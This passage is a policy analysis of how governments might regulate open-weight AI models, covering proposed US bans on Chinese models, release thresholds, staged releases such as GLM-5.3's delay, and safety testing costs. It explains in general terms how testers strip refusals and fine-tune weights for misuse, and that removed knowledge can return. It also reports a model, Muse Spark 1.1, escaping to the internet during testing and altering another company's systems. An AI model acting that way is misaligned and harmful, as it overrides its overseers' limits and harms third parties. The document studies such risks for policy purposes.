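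### What Washington considered

American officials discussed four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. It also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four measures.

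Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. By then some of those officials had left, and the White House was accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites New York Times reporting that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

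In August the White House set up a voluntary review of closed models before release. It has not published the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text does not restrict open models after their release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

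Congress was considering narrower rules at that point. One House bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or any model substantially derived from theirs. This includes derivation through distillation, so the rule could cover an American model trained heavily on Qwen's answers.

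### Whom would a ban bind?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. American law makes it difficult to ban the weights themselves. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what Americans could send it but would not stop them from downloading its models. A president could try emergency economic powers instead, but the statute granting them exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution.

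The government can restrict an open-weight model more easily when companies must do business with its developer to host it. Moonshot is trying to earn money from K3, and its licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with the company. Sanctions that stopped Americans from dealing with Moonshot could therefore remove K3 from the biggest American clouds. They would have much less effect on a model that anyone may host without permission.

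MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban but wants to outlaw models that fail safety tests. He argues that such a rule is enforceable because people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on clouds like Amazon's, and American law can reach both. The Atlantic Council raises some awkward cases, such as an American company with a copy on its own servers, or an adapted version hosted in Europe. The effect would vary a great deal from user to user:

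| User | What an American ban could do |
|---|---|
| Company renting the model from an American cloud | Make the cloud withdraw it |
| American company running its own copy | Threaten penalties, if officials find out |
| American start-up selling a renamed, adapted version | Threaten penalties, if officials can prove where the weights came from |
| European company with a European host | Almost nothing |
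| Criminal gang with a copy | Make it harder to rent suitable machines in the United States |

A ban would therefore affect law-abiding American businesses most. It would hinder attackers somewhat if the model were as large as K3, which few of them could run on their own hardware, but very little if the model could run on a desktop computer.

The cost to customers depends on which open models remain. In the earlier example of a $20 task, an open model that succeeded 80% of the time limited the closed seller to $3. Suppose a ban removed that model, and the best American open model cost the same to run but succeeded 70% of the time. The limit would rise to

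$1 + $20 × (0.9 − 0.7) = $5

If the government banned every open model, the limit would be $18, unless another closed company charged less. The increase would quickly affect start-ups. In a July letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other signatories cited a survey in which nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products.

A ban is also a poor answer to distillation, because the copying happens through the closed company's own service. Stout argues that the company is best placed to notice suspicious accounts and payments. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced defences in October and said they had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. These defences protect Anthropic's research without taking models away from its customers, but they don't prevent misuse of weights that are already public.

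In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The exemption was realistic, since nobody can keep a public file from foreigners, but it let developers escape the controls by publishing their weights. The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, according to *The open weight paradox*. Companies that publish their weights also seem to fall outside the August 2026 review.

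### Setting a threshold and testing for it

Under conditional openness, developers publish most models freely and follow extra rules only for the most dangerous ones. This requires a threshold of ability at which the extra rules begin. Regulators often use training compute to set it because compute is easy to count, but distillation and better engineering let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as how often it takes over a simulated company network, tracks the danger more closely but takes more work to measure.

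Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a closed service, because a closed provider can block some harmful requests and so can safely offer a somewhat more dangerous model. They judge an open release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. More capable models could therefore be released if hospitals and networks were better defended. The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

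The developer then has to test the most dangerous version that someone else could make from its weights. Testers remove the model's refusals, train it further on the harmful task, and measure the result. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 with models adapted for biological and cyber misuse. An attacker doesn't need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy.

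Testers also need to make enough attempts. If the threshold were a 20% success rate on the UK's simulated network, K3's one success in ten tries would not show whether the model had crossed it. Ten successes in a hundred tries would put the true rate at roughly 5% to 18%, which is below the threshold. UK AISI calculated that each attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so a hundred would cost only $4,600. Most of the cost of a serious evaluation probably comes from the specialists who design the tests and interpret the results.

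### Choosing how to release

After testing, the developer has four main options.

| Decision | Who gets the weights | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone | Customers can choose any host | Nobody can reverse it |
| Delay | Selected partners or nobody at first, then everyone | Defenders can prepare | A short delay helps only those who repair quickly |
| Restricted access | Approved users | Researchers and some customers can work with the weights | One leaked copy defeats it |
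| No release | Nobody outside the company | The developer can monitor and withdraw the model | Customers depend on the developer |

Tse and colleagues recommend full release for models in a green zone, delayed or restricted release for those in a yellow zone, and no release for those in a red zone until the developer has reduced the risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want stricter conditions for stronger models, and would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how the most sensitive models might eventually be released only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases.

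The two proposals differ most on models slightly behind the frontier. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with closed models. A model ahead of the closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well behind would need only simple checks. Özcan and colleagues put more weight on whether the developer can show that the release is safe. K3.1 Pro, about five months behind in cyber, might get fairly light treatment if regulators emphasized the comparison with closed models. But it would be just as able to attack a hospital after Anthropic released a better model. The comparison is useful for deciding which models to test first, but the release decision should depend on the harm a model could do and how ready defenders are.

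Another disagreement concerns models that escape human control. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a weak reason to ignore it, because nobody can recall a faulty model once its weights are public. Z.ai, a company that their framework would govern, also co-wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

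Both proposals leave much to the developer. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that outsiders often cannot check whether a company followed its own safety policy. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

### What the GLM-5.3 delay achieved

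Z.ai used the yellow zone in August 2026, when it planned a two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights and cited the model's hacking ability as the reason. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then opened its service to more users, and finally published the weights. By 24 September, Hedlin was listing GLM-5.3 among the leading open-weight models.

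Z.ai does not seem to have published an account of what changed in the meantime. It had said it would use the time to strengthen the model's safety controls, but the later tests by Anthropic and Epoch AI suggest that the controls remained weak.

The delay may have done more for defenders. Z.ai says that more than 1,000 of the flaws its GLM models have found are serious, including some in the core of the Linux operating system, and early access gave partners a chance to start on repairs. But two weeks is very short for this work. Suppose a repair is ready on the first day, and every 30 days half of the remaining users install it. After t days the protected share is

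1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives 28% after 14 days and 88% after 90. A two-week delay would leave most users exposed, even with a repair available immediately.

A longer delay need not harm customers much. If Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 through its own service for 90 days before publishing the weights, competition from the model would limit Anthropic's prices during that time. Customers couldn't run their own copies or choose among hosts until the weights were published, so they would have less protection against losing access. This arrangement would be harder for Chinese companies because it suits developers with plenty of chips.

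### Protections inside the weights

Developers would need fewer delays if they could publish a model that nobody could make dangerous. The best method so far is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which it was much harder to teach harmful skills to models trained on filtered data than to models patched after training. The filtered models did just as well on unrelated tasks.

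Filtering training data has limits, because a user can give the model the missing information in a prompt or connect it to a search engine. Researchers also do not yet know exactly which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering should work best where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised, as with some research on viruses. That is fortunate, because delaying a release helps least in biology, where vaccines can take so long to develop. Filtering is much harder in cybersecurity, because a model has to learn how software fails in order to repair it.

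Removing knowledge after training has worked less well. Some methods only hide the knowledge, and researchers have brought it back by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers can also add a second model that screens prompts and answers, but anyone with the weights can switch it off. The second model still prevents some accidents and gives honest companies a starting point for their own controls.

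A more ambitious idea is modular training, in which the developer trains the model to hold certain abilities in separate parts of the network, then leaves those parts out of the public release. A company could reserve the hacking module for approved defenders and publish the rest. Researchers have shown this only in small models, so nobody knows whether abilities would separate as cleanly in a frontier model. Encryption that lets a model run only on authorised chips is also untested at that size.

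None of these methods would make a model with K3.1 Pro's hacking skills safe to publish. Filtering is still worth doing now for biology, and a developer that filters well could reasonably face a shorter delay.

### Would mandatory tests protect the incumbents?

Suppose a full set of safety tests costs $5 million. For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, that is

$5 million ÷ $20 million = 25%

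A $5 million test would cost a company with $50 billion 0.01% of that sum, and it may add no expense at all, because the company probably runs similar tests already. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, and a costly test that keeps newcomers out would be a good example.

The suspicion has some basis. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, the leading labs or their allies proposed banning open-source models. David Sacks accused the "leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei denies ever seeking a ban on open weights, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that he did not support one, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies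 say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A company could support sanctions on Moonshot without wanting to ban open weights in general, so the reports and the denials may all be accurate.

A safety test can still be useful when there is a commercial motive behind it. MacCarthy points out that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during testing and altered another company's systems, and that Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version. Testing the closed model but not the open one would make little sense.

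Measuring the burden against revenue also overstates it for some newcomers. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released an open model with 501 billion weights in October. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company, according to Zhou, so a $5 million test would cost about 0.6% of that investment. The burden would be much heavier for Ai2, because adding the test to the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 would nearly triple the total.

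An exemption for weaker models would solve Ai2's problem for a while, since Olmo 3 is far from the frontier. But small models keep improving, and cheap ones would eventually cross a fixed danger threshold. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare small developers, but they would then be exempting models they had once considered dangerous.

Public funding deals with this better. In 2024, NTIA's *Policy approaches* described an option in which the US government would build its own capacity to evaluate powerful models continuously. The British and American testers who examined K3 before its release have shown that governments can test even a foreign developer's model. Twenty evaluations a year at $5 million each would cost $100 million. A levy on revenue could pay for them without favouring large companies. At a rate of 0.1%, the company with $20 million in revenue would pay $20,000, and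 the one with $50 billion would pay $50 million.

Waiting for a decision can cost a company as much as the test itself. A start-up that spends $10 million a month will spend nearly $5 million during a two-week wait, so testers need a firm deadline. Rules should also stop officials from using safety as an excuse to block a model they dislike. Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. The U.S. Supreme Court set a precedent for such protections when states licensed films. It required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor.

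Independent testers would reduce the government's control, but they may not be impartial. A tester that relies on Anthropic for most of its income may hesitate to fail Anthropic's models, or may be too hard on a rival's. Testers also make mistakes. Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because Irregular, the outside firm testing it, had set up the test wrongly. A public body could assign testers at random and pay them from the levy, which would at least prevent developers from choosing the most lenient tester.

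### When the developer is in another country

A national rule delays a dangerous capability only until someone abroad publishes a similar model:

months gained = months until a comparable foreign release

If an American company holds back an open model that is three months ahead of anything from China, defenders gain up to three months, but they gain nothing if a better Chinese model is already public. As of late 2026, the strongest open models are Chinese, so a rule that covered only American developers would make little difference to attackers and would weaken the main alternative to Chinese models.

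A country can extend its reach by regulating the companies that host models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Large clouds and download sites are the obvious candidates. Tse and colleagues suggest that such companies check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Unlike a ban, this would leave honest customers with a choice of hosts, though a small host might find identity checks expensive.

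MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give Moonshot a strong reason to cooperate, because its Kimi models account for most of American businesses' spending on open models. But a developer that earns nothing in America could ignore the rule.

Only an agreement with China would cover most of the strongest open-weight developers. MacCarthy thinks the US and Chinese governments could cooperate on narrow technical risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, as they already do against networks that share child abuse material. After the September 2026 summit, the US announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Neither government has announced a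 shared limit on publishing weights.

A limited agreement looks possible. Under China's draft export rules, Beijing would already learn of major releases in advance, and a Chinese standards committee has recommended clearer rules on disclosing the risks of open models. The two governments could agree to test each very capable model for a short list of dangers, by a fixed deadline, before its weights are released. Each would have to let the other's experts examine a model that might be useful for spying, so they might begin with biology, because neither gains from an accidental pandemic.

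Such an agreement would be easier to check than a limit on secret training, because releases are public, but a breach would be harder to repair. A company could claim that someone had stolen and leaked its weights, and by the time investigators found out, copies would have spread widely. Developers in France, Japan or the United Arab Emirates could also publish a strong model, so the two governments would eventually need other countries to join.
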